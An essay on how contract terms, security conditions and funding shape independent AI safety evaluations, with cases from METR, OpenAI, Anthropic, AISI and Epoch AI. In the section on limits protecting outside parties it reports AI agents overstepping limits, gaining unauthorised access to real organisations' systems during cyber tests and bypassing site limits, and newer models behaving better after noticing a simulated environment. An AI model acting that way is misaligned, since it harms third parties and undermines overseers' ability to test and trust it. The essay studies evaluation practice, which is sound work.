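Developers can also learn too much from evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of *mutual privacy*, in which each side needs some of the other's information but wants to keep some of its own private. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the developer's servers receive the questions as readable text, which could end up in training data, even by accident. The next model might then learn to refuse the particular questions used in a safety test while still answering similar ones.

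Such leaks are common enough to worry about. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. It also cites research showing that leaks inflate scores, and do so more for larger models. Some test owners already hold questions back for this reason. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, let OpenAI's o3 model take only the "semi-private" version because they did not want to expose the fully private questions.

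The usual protection is *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not keep the evaluator's prompts or the model's outputs. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, Anthropic used it for outside evaluations, and OpenAI offered it on request, before release, where technically feasible. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they did not log or keep inputs and outputs. But Google DeepMind's evaluators also gave it prompts and responses where they had agreed to, and zero data retention does little to protect questions that the company has received another way.

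An evaluator cannot inspect a developer's servers, so it has to trust the developer's promise of zero data retention. Zero retention also prevents the developer from checking the logs for misuse of a model without safeguards. The two sides can compromise by logging which account used the model, when and how much, but not the text. METR's March incident suggests that such a log would still be useful, since the warning sign was the volume of use.

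### The double-blind test of August 2026

Technology can replace some of this trust. In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test in which the evaluators could not see the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and Google could not see the questions. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from AILuminate, a safety test owned by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

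The method relies on an *enclave*, a protected computing environment. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe roughly the following procedure.

1. One party starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each party checks that this is the software it agreed to.
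3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its questions and test code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that a tool confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

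The pilot fell short of this design in step 4. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code stayed in a form that neither AVERI nor the tool could check. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Unchecked code is the most obvious way for questions to leave the enclave.

Step 2 also had weaknesses. Google publishes the expected fingerprints for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders could not confirm them by rebuilding the individual versions, because rebuilding requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report that contained the fingerprint. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against them. Here, the same company owned the cloud provider and the model, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the basic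 design requires.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google, says the method eliminates the choice between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. Given these gaps, the safer claim is that the pilot made a leak much harder. The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial by the UK's institute and Anthropic, which used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect.

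A developer could in principle upload a safer version of its model to the enclave, because nothing in the procedure compares the uploaded weights with those of the model that customers use. The enclave also has to block outgoing messages, so it suits lists of questions better than tests of agents that work on the open internet. The pilot ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. The computing overhead is less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues say that most of the delay now comes from legal agreements and code review.

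Keeping an evaluation's questions secret does not guarantee that its results will be published. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and that nobody published a safety score for the model.

### A rule for security conditions

A security condition defeats the purpose of an evaluation if a dangerous model and a safe one would produce the same result under it. A condition is proportionate if the evaluator can still distinguish the two models and keep the evidence, and the sponsor can identify what the condition protects.

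Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more infectious. The evaluator can accept a ban on copying the weights, because it can run the same test on the developer's servers. A rule that allows only the filtered version would prevent it from answering this question, because that version may refuse whether or not the model is able to help. The evaluator should then look for another way to protect what the rule was meant to protect, such as testing the helpful-only model at the developer's offices. If the developer will not agree, the evaluator can still test the safeguards, but it should not publish a conclusion about what the model can do.

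Many conditions fall between these two. For example, with a cap of 50 attempts per question, an evaluator would miss a one-in-100 behavior about 60% of the time. A scientist has to decide whether that miss rate is acceptable for the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw.

The following table applies the four tiers to common limits. It assumes that the evaluator may disclose each one.

| Limit | Tier | What would make it easier to accept |
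|---|---|---|
| The weights stay on the developer's servers | 1 | Nothing needed |
| Only named staff may see the outputs | 1 with an independent reviewer, otherwise 2 | A reviewer with the same access |
| No raw reasoning text | 2 | Reading it at the developer's offices |
| No fine-tuning | 2 | Fine-tuning an isolated copy |
| The developer keeps the test questions | 2 | Zero data retention or an enclave |
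| Only the filtered version | 1 for a test of the product, 3 for a test of what the model can do | Supervised use of the helpful-only model |
| The evaluator must destroy its transcripts | 3 | An independent custodian who keeps a sealed copy |

As before, limits in Tiers 1 and 2 move up a tier for the gravest dangers. A Tier 3 limit that the evaluator may not disclose to readers belongs in Tier 4, because readers would take a test that could not detect the danger as evidence that the danger was absent.

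## Conditions on methods and scope

An evaluator with deep access can still publish a misleading result if the sponsor decides how the evaluator uses that access. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps beginners break into company networks. Beginners succeed 10% of the time with no help, 20% with a search engine and 25% with the model. The model multiplies their success rate by two and a half compared with no help, but adds five percentage points compared with the search engine. Both results are correct, so whoever chooses the comparison determines how much the model appears to help.

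A sponsor can influence other parts of the design in the same way. It may allow questions only about well-defended networks, forbid a tool that real attackers use, supply an early version of the model, or end each attempt after two hours when the model needs five. The sponsor may have a good reason for any of these, such as cost, so the evaluator learns little by guessing at motives. The evaluator should instead work out what each choice prevents it from finding.

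### Questions that METR had to justify in advance

METR gathered part of the evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report* by sending the four companies a questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, writes in *Planned Obsolescence* that each question's link to the risk of misaligned AI had to be immediately obvious to the companies, so METR had to plan its argument about risk before it asked anything.

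This worked for dangers that METR already had in mind. It could ask, for example, whether any model's architecture let it think in "neuralese", an internal code, instead of English. All four companies said no. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have raised concerns that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door; even an honest answer would leave out doors that nobody had noticed.

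Secrecy narrowed the inquiry further. Lawyers and communications staff looked at the companies' answers before METR received them, and for months only a very small group at METR could discuss the material. When the group could talk to more people, it learned of considerations it had missed.

Cotra would prefer outside scientists to see almost everything that a company's own researchers see, but concedes that this would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. A more modest clause could let evaluators ask a few open-ended questions, and a second round of questions after the first answers arrive. The companies could already remove any of their non-public facts from METR's public report, so open-ended questions would have given METR more information without forcing the companies to publish it. Answering them would still have taken company staff time, and METR would have had more secrets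 to protect.

### The methodology review of gpt-oss

OpenAI uses "independent evaluation" to mean open-ended work in which outsiders apply their own methods and reach their own conclusion. In a methodology review, outsiders assess the developer's experiments instead. OpenAI chose a methodology review in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download and retrain.

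*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, explains that testing the released version would not have been enough, because determined attackers could fine-tune the model to stop it refusing or train it directly for harmful work. OpenAI therefore did this itself, in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether the model could reach the danger level the company calls "High".

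METR (2025), one of the reviewers, received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it proposed extra tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

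METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's own count was nine. The difference is probably a request that METR considered only partly addressed.

The review improved the experiments. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a model that passed it might count as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test, and OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance, reran all the models and added similar exercises to the malicious training. According to the paper's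 abstract, the fine-tuned gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, which was below the High level.

OpenAI partly addressed the request for clear criteria for "High". It first said that it makes a holistic judgment, then that it had registered internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. The reviewers could therefore help OpenAI measure the model more accurately, but they could not check how far the result was from the threshold for "High". The only material edit that OpenAI requested in METR's account also concerned these criteria. METR had mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one when discussing them, and OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

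OpenAI thought a review was a better fit because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. Outsiders who tried to repeat them would probably have learned little about the worst case. This is a convincing reason for OpenAI to do the training, but a weaker reason for it to do all the testing too. Writing a set of unseen questions doesn't require a large computer, and OpenAI could have run the fine-tuned model on them in front of the reviewers.

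A reviewer should claim only what its work supports. METR could say that OpenAI had dealt with most of METR's urgent concerns about the method, but not that METR had tested gpt-oss and found it safe. A developer's announcement should not suggest that METR had done so.

### Limits that protect people outside the test

Some limits on methods exist because tests can harm third parties. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

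The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had opened the internet connection on purpose, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do and its test agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, though AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

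Anthropic went further in its own testing in October. After finding more cases of Claude acting on outside websites in ways nobody intended, it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work reliably. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Anthropic accepted losing evidence about its own models, which makes it easier to believe that the limit is protective.

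Anthropic also sets conditions for outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it asks of organisations that run cyber tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The test runs in a sealed environment, by default without internet access, and the evaluator checks the seal before each evaluation.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.
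- The prompt states the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "Do not access the internet" is better than "you have no internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. It alerts a person and ends the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Most of these conditions make the test better as well as safer. For example, an impossible task doesn't measure a model's skill. But the monitor can distort the score. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 30 succeed, 50 fail and the monitor stops 20. The success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the stopped runs as failures and 37.5% if it leaves them out. It could have been as high as 50% if every stopped run had gone on to succeed by permitted means. The evaluator should report how many runs succeeded, failed and were stopped, so that readers can see the range.

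Evaluators using a sealed environment also can't learn how a model behaves when it knows that its targets are real. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions less often than the model involved in the incident, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Evaluators should usually accept this gap, because closing it directly would expose strangers to an attack.

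Some tests need internet access. For those, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to see whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Any protective limit should come with an exception like this, and the agreement should specify who decides on an exception and by when.

### Usage terms that deter testing

People who test a public model rarely negotiate with its developer, but they accept its terms of service. These usually forbid requests for dangerous material, and a safety tester has to make such requests to find out whether the model refuses them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

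Such terms can change what researchers study even if no company enforces them. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to pick milder attacks, or to test text when images would reveal more, because the consequences of bolder work are uncertain. They base this on informal discussions with colleagues, so nobody knows how common the problem is, and studies that researchers decided not to attempt are especially hard to count.

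They proposed two protections. Under a legal *safe harbor*, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone whose account the company has closed. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits vet the accounts, or they could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

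More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. The brief drew on the 2024 study, so it is weak evidence about what changed between 2024 and 2025.

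Companies have since made it easier to report flaws, mostly under rules they set themselves. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding software flaws, launched a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes.

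In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began accepting public reports of safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security flaws. Its separate biology programme is more restrictive, because OpenAI selects the testers and has them sign an NDA. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing and to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. The limit on testing suits ordinary software, where one successful attempt is proof, but not a study of how often a model gives dangerous answers, which may take hundreds of attempts.

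An evaluator planning such a study should ask for written permission that lists the evaluator's accounts, the kinds of request it will make and the dates. If an automated filter still blocks an account, the company should have to restore access within a day or two, since a long suspension could use up the whole testing period.

### Licences that forbid published comparisons

Software companies can control comparisons more directly with a *DeWitt clause*, a licence term that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the company's consent. It is named after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who helped to publish tests of database software in the early 1980s. Oracle's product did badly, and Oracle then banned such publications in its licence. Other database companies followed. In 2003, a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from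 using a similar term, but mainly because the wording misled customers, so the ruling did not outlaw these clauses in general.

If a company's consent is needed to publish a comparison, it will readily agree to those it wins, so the published results make every company with such a clause look better than it is. For AI safety, a ban on comparisons without consent would make it hard to say whether a new model is more dangerous than those already on sale, which is often what a regulator most wants to know.

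A ban on competing use can have a similar effect without mentioning benchmarks. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, citing terms that forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, including on safety-related subjects. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify. The same prompts can be used for a safety comparison and for a rival's product research, so if an evaluator also works for the developer's competitors, its agreement should state that it may compare models and publish the comparison.

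### A test for each limit

For each limit, the evaluator should write down the conclusion that the limit prevents it from drawing. It can then look for another way to test that conclusion, or narrow its claim to what the evidence supports. The table applies this to six common limits.

| Limit | Conclusion it rules out | Another method | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions approved in advance | There are no unexpected problems | Open-ended questions and a second round | No problems of the kinds we asked about |
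| Only the sponsor's tools | Better tools would not help the model | Some runs with the evaluator's tools | The result with these tools |
| An early version of the model | The released model lacks the ability | Repeating part of the test on the final version | The result for the early version |
| No internet access | The model behaves well when its targets are real | Supervised access to a few approved sites | Behavior in a sealed environment |
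| No published comparisons | The model is no more dangerous than its rivals | A separate test by someone free to publish | The result for one model |
| A two-hour stop | The model would fail with more time | Letting a sample of failed attempts continue | The result within two hours |

A stopping point deserves this check even in a generous agreement. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR all the time METR considers necessary, but it could still refuse an extension. If it did, METR would have to say which questions remained open.

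The ban on fine-tuning in the invented agreement from earlier sections shows how a limit on methods changes what evaluators can claim. The model broke into four of ten test networks. Suppose it refused to attack two others and tried but failed to break into the remaining four. The developer has said it will add safeguards before release if the model can break into six or more.

The evaluator can still conclude that the model can break into at least four networks, because a ban on fine-tuning can hide abilities but not create them. The evaluator cannot conclude that the model is below the threshold of six, because the two refusals alone could make up the difference, and extra training might help with the other four networks. METR had a similar problem in mind when it asked OpenAI for gpt-oss's refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, counted separately from failures of ability.

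The evaluator should first ask for another method. Testing a helpful-only version of the model would show what happens on the two networks that the model refused to attack. Suppose it breaks into one of them, bringing the total to five. To learn whether training adds more, the evaluator could choose some practice networks, have the developer fine-tune an isolated copy on them, and watch that copy attempt the original ten. If the copy breaks into seven, the developer has to add the safeguards, even though the first test suggested they weren't needed.

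If the developer refuses both requests, the evaluator has to narrow the claim:

> The version we received broke into four of ten networks and refused to attack two. We could not fine-tune it, so we cannot say whether an attacker who fine-tuned it would reach the threshold of six networks.

This gap is most serious if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then run the missing experiment. In that case, the evaluator should not let the developer cite the evaluation as evidence that the model is below the threshold.

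## Payment, free computing and ownership of tests

An evaluator that stops a developer from citing a test may not get the developer's next contract. The evaluator can have this in mind while writing even if no clause mentions it. Free use of models, ownership of the test questions, and grants that will soon need renewing can also create financial influence over an evaluation.

OpenAI's promise never to tie payment to results protects only the evaluator's fee for the current job. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for four tests a year at $200,000 each, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing next year's work by 25 percentage points. The report then costs the evaluator an expected 0.25 × $800,000 = $200,000, the same as its fee for one test. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian describes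 the same worry, that an auditor's business might dry up after an unfavorable report.

Recent agreements leave this kind of renewal open. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the contracts OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. Under one of them, Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Both sides say they intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions. METR has a preliminary agreement for a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides have yet to agree on its scope. Like SecureBio at Anthropic, Transluce and METR may be writing up their first findings while the developer decides how much to show them next. A contract could avoid this by fixing the dates and access for the second phase at the start, and by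 listing the few reasons, such as a security breach, for which the developer may cancel that phase.

Evaluators who depend on being invited back also find it hard to reject bad terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then got only four days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

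### Fees, donations and free tokens

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money at all. Apollo Research wants to be paid at market rates, because it thinks evaluation should develop like well-established industries. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on that company's evaluation. This last rule matters because many evaluators used to work for developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees usually have to keep their shares for some time before they can sell them.

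METR now refuses money from AI developers and gifts from their employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising post that appears to predate this policy, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR can now afford the stricter rule. According to CNBC, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. An evaluator without wealthy donors would probably have to charge fees or close.

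METR still accepts free *tokens*, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so if a developer withdrew them, METR's work on other companies' models could slow too. The quantities are so large that the $600,000 theft of credits in March didn't stand out. In a report quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing adds to its incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

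Some of METR's ties to AI companies are personal. It works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs, and some people on the project had close relationships with company employees. METR says its new conflict-of-interest policy balances the skills a project needs against the risk of bias. A strict ban on such ties would be difficult for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, in a field where most experts have worked with or for the same few companies.

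Refusing company money doesn't make an evaluator neutral, because donors can have preferences too. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the risks of AI. A donor who already believes that AI is very dangerous might prefer an alarming result to a reassuring one. However, METR's fairly reassuring report on GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence that its donors do not determine its conclusions.

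An evaluator's other business with the developer is harder to defend than a fee for the evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this directly. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. If Accenture earns more from selling those tools than from evaluating them, readers can learn little from the evaluation fee about what Accenture could lose by criticising Anthropic.

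A possible takeover creates a similar problem. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is another of OpenAI's four new assessors. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But that sum is far larger than any evaluation fee, so an agreement should forbid takeover talks during the work and for perhaps a year afterwards.

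### FrontierMath

Ownership of a test called FrontierMath caused the best-documented dispute over a sponsor's money. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure AI models' abilities. It doesn't measure safety, but people who worry about dangerous AI use such tests to judge how fast models are improving.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching the agreement, under which OpenAI provided money and technical help. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission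 to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

The public learned of OpenAI's role in stages. Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI. It received permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

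More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to FrontierMath. A complaint on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that many of them did not know who was paying. To prevent leaks, they had signed NDAs and followed strict rules against discussing the problems by email or writing them in online editors. Some would reasonably have assumed that no AI company had the answers.

In reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and what OpenAI could see. Epoch said in a fuller statement that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, though not systematically, and had not named the company. The contract therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI to contributors, but not why it did not tell many of them that there was a corporate sponsor.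 Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition.

Readers also wanted to know whether OpenAI had used the problems to improve o3. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Several commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing, while one contributor doubted that this would help, since nobody could check compliance. Others noticed that the promise left a gap, because a developer can run a test on many experimental versions of a model and keep the one that scores best without training on the questions. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further than the verbal agreement and said that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3, but Epoch had no way to confirm this.

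Epoch's remedy was the set of 50 problems with hidden solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on this set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A set of this size can reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them will fall between about 13% and 37% in 95 tests out of 100, so a model that can solve only 20% could easily escape notice. OpenAI would also receive the 50 problem statements, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

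Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. By then, OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems.

Under the four-tier scheme, OpenAI's access to the questions would have been a Tier 2 condition if Epoch had been free to disclose it. Secrecy made the access much worse, because a developer that can practise on a test can change the result, and readers who think the test is private have no reason to discount the score. Access combined with secrecy belongs in Tier 4 until the evaluator may name the sponsor and disclose what the sponsor can see.

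One good feature of the arrangement was Epoch's right to test any model and publish the score. But OpenAI controls whether the questions are shared, so it must consent before other research groups can check them for errors or rival developers can practise on them. A comparison between those developers' models and OpenAI's may therefore be unfair even if Epoch runs every test itself.

### Owning the questions

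OpenAI's contracts with evaluators may have similar effects. In the published excerpt on publication terms, the evaluator either keeps the right to use its own "work product" or gets that right when OpenAI "licenses back" the work. A licence back makes sense only if OpenAI owns the work. The excerpt allows only non-commercial use, so an evaluator that charges for its work, such as Apollo, might build a test for OpenAI and be unable to use it in paid work for Anthropic.

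An evaluator can avoid most of this by attaching a list of its existing tests to the contract and stating that it still owns them. For new tests, it can offer the sponsor a licence to use the questions once the evaluator has retired them. If a sponsor insists on owning new questions because it paid for them, the evaluator should at least keep the right to run them on any model, show them to independent reviewers and hold back some of the answers.

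Another option is to give the test to everyone. Anthropic's $5 million grant programme for evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing offers money, access to its models and technical support. Anthropic says grantees will work fully independently and publish their evaluations as open-source projects that any developer can use. This condition prevents Anthropic from suppressing an evaluation or keeping it from competitors, but developers may then train on the questions.

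Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, instead recommended that researchers keep a representative set of questions out of any published test and measure whether models do worse on those questions. The recommendation appeared in its *Request for Proposals* for better capability evaluations, which closed in April 2025. Grantees could combine this with Anthropic's approach by publishing their code and most of the questions, if the grant agreement lets them keep the rest private.

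A funder also chooses the subject of the tests it pays for. Open Philanthropy wanted new tests only of AI *agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and only of abilities relevant to global catastrophes. It preferred tests in which a high score would be strong evidence of danger. These priorities are defensible, and applicants knew them in advance. But if several large funders share them, an evaluator may struggle to pay for work on less catastrophic harms, even though no funder has forbidden it.

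Funders publish more about what they want to support than about the contracts that grantees sign. There appears to be little public information about how major AI safety funders handle publication, ownership and termination, so applicants should ask for the standard agreement before they write a proposal. They should look for three things:

- The grantee may publish without the funder's consent, including results that the funder dislikes.
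- The grantee owns the test, or at least may keep using it after the grant ends.
- The funder may end the grant early only for stated reasons, such as misuse of the money, and pays for work already done.

A funder's right to end the grant at any time for any reason would be a Tier 2 condition. A team that finds an awkward result halfway through a project might hesitate to pursue it for fear of losing the grant, even though the condition doesn't let the funder edit the report.

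### Evidence that funding affects conclusions

Nobody appears to have measured how funding affects the results of AI safety evaluations. The best evidence again comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. At that second ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies reached favorable conclusions, about 67 out of 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would.

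The usual checks for flaws in a study's design did not explain the difference. A company can influence results in ways these checks miss, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by not publishing a disappointing trial. But companies may also choose to test the drugs most likely to work, which would make some of the difference real.

These figures don't apply directly to AI. Drug companies often design the trials they sponsor, own the data and control publication, so the effect may come from that control as much as from the money. An AI evaluator that takes a fee but chooses its own methods and publishes freely may be less exposed to the developer's influence than one that takes no fee but needs the developer's approval to publish.

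Paid AI evaluators are closer to financial auditors, who are also paid by the companies they judge. Koivula and Tlaie cite research that found auditors were systematically biased towards conclusions that suit management. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from consulting for it. Accenture's two roles at Anthropic carry the same kind of risk, though there is no evidence that they have affected Accenture's work.

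### What it costs to lose a sponsor

An evaluator can estimate how much it depends on each sponsor by working out how long it could continue without that sponsor. For example, a hypothetical evaluator spends $5 million a year and has $1.5 million in reserve. One sponsor, a developer, pays it $1 million in fees and provides free computing that would cost $2 million at normal prices.

| Sponsor | Cash per year | Free computing | Share of cash | Share of all support | Reserve lasts without it |
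|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $2.0 million | None | 40% | 29% | 9 months |
| Government | $1.5 million | None | 30% | 21% | 12 months |
| Developer | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | 20% | 43% | 6 months |
| Small donors together | $0.5 million | None | 10% | 7% | 36 months |

The developer is only the third-largest source of money in the evaluator's accounts, and the evaluator's reserve could replace the developer's fees for 18 months. But if the developer withdrew, the evaluator would also have to buy the computing it now gets free. Its total loss would be $3 million a year, and the reserve would last six months. The evaluator would therefore lose more by offending the developer than by offending any other sponsor.

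The calculation assumes that the evaluator keeps doing the same work, but the evaluator could run fewer tests. It would also need less computing if most of the free computing was used on the developer's own models. The loss is harder to cope with if the computing also supports tests of other companies' models, as METR's does.

### Several funders, advance payment and pooled funds

A cap on any one sponsor's share of support should count free computing at its normal price. If a 25% cap covered only cash, the developer in the example would pass easily, while the foundation and the government would both exceed it. If the cap covered all support, the government would pass and the developer would be furthest over the limit. A young organisation with one donor cannot meet any such cap, but it could set a date for meeting it and publish its largest sponsor's share in the meantime. Several sponsors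 from the same industry provide less protection than the same number from different industries, because they may all dislike the same finding.

Payment in advance is simpler. The sponsor pays the whole fee before testing starts, or puts it in an account from which a third party pays the evaluator on delivery. The sponsor then can't withhold money over an unwelcome conclusion, but it can still choose a different evaluator next time. A contract for a fixed number of evaluations, such as those of the developer's next three major models, would deal with both problems while it lasted.

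Pooled funding goes further by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that each large company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. One company's contribution near the bottom of that range would almost match what METR received in 2024. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

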